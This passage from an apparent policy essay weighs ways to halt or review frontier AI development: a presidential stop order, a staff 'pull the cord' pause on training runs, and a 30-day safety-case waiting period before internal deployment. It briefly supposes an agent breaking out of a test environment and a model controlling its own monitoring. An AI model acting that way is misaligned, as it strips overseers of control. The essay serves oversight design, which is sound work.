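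But the President has no deadline for deciding, and the company could continue in the meantime. The Energy Secretary works for the President, who can tell DOE to stop an activity. Because the head of a private company does not, Congress would also have to give the President explicit power to halt the model's use.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a much faster procedure. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. They might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. An employee could misuse this power to sabotage the project, but the need for quick approval would limit the damage.

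Congress could require private developers to have a similar procedure, extend it to internal use, and let resident inspectors start a pause. The procedure would work well if an agent were breaking out of a test environment. It would be less useful in the example, where the monitoring has a weakness but nothing has gone wrong yet. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether that was an emergency.

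### Would a review before deployment help?

A required review would prevent the delay only if it came before the company started using the model internally. If the law required a review only before public release, the model in the example could help build its successor without any review.

The review would also have to be quick. The NRC's 18-month limit for reactor reviews would allow five doublings at METR's estimated pace. A company couldn't use the new model during that time, so the delay would no longer put the public at risk. But the company would lose a great deal of money, and foreign competitors might not have to wait. Congress probably wouldn't accept such a delay unless it already believed the models were extremely dangerous.

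A shorter waiting period might be easier to pass into law. Before using a much more capable model internally, or giving a model important new permissions, a company would have to submit a safety case and wait 30 days for the board's advice. It would then have to publish a reply, with trade secrets removed, before going ahead. In the example, the board could object to the model controlling its own monitoring before the company allowed it.

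Thirty days is short for a thorough review. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 78 days, although it covered much more than one model. Inspectors already working at the company could know most of the background from the start, and the board could ask for more time if the company withheld evidence. Companies that update their models continuously might split a large change into small ones to avoid a review, so the rule would have to be based on the total change since the last review.

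Even then, the company could reject the advice and start using the model on day 31. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the board or a regulator a veto, and someone would have to decide how much evidence of safety was enough.
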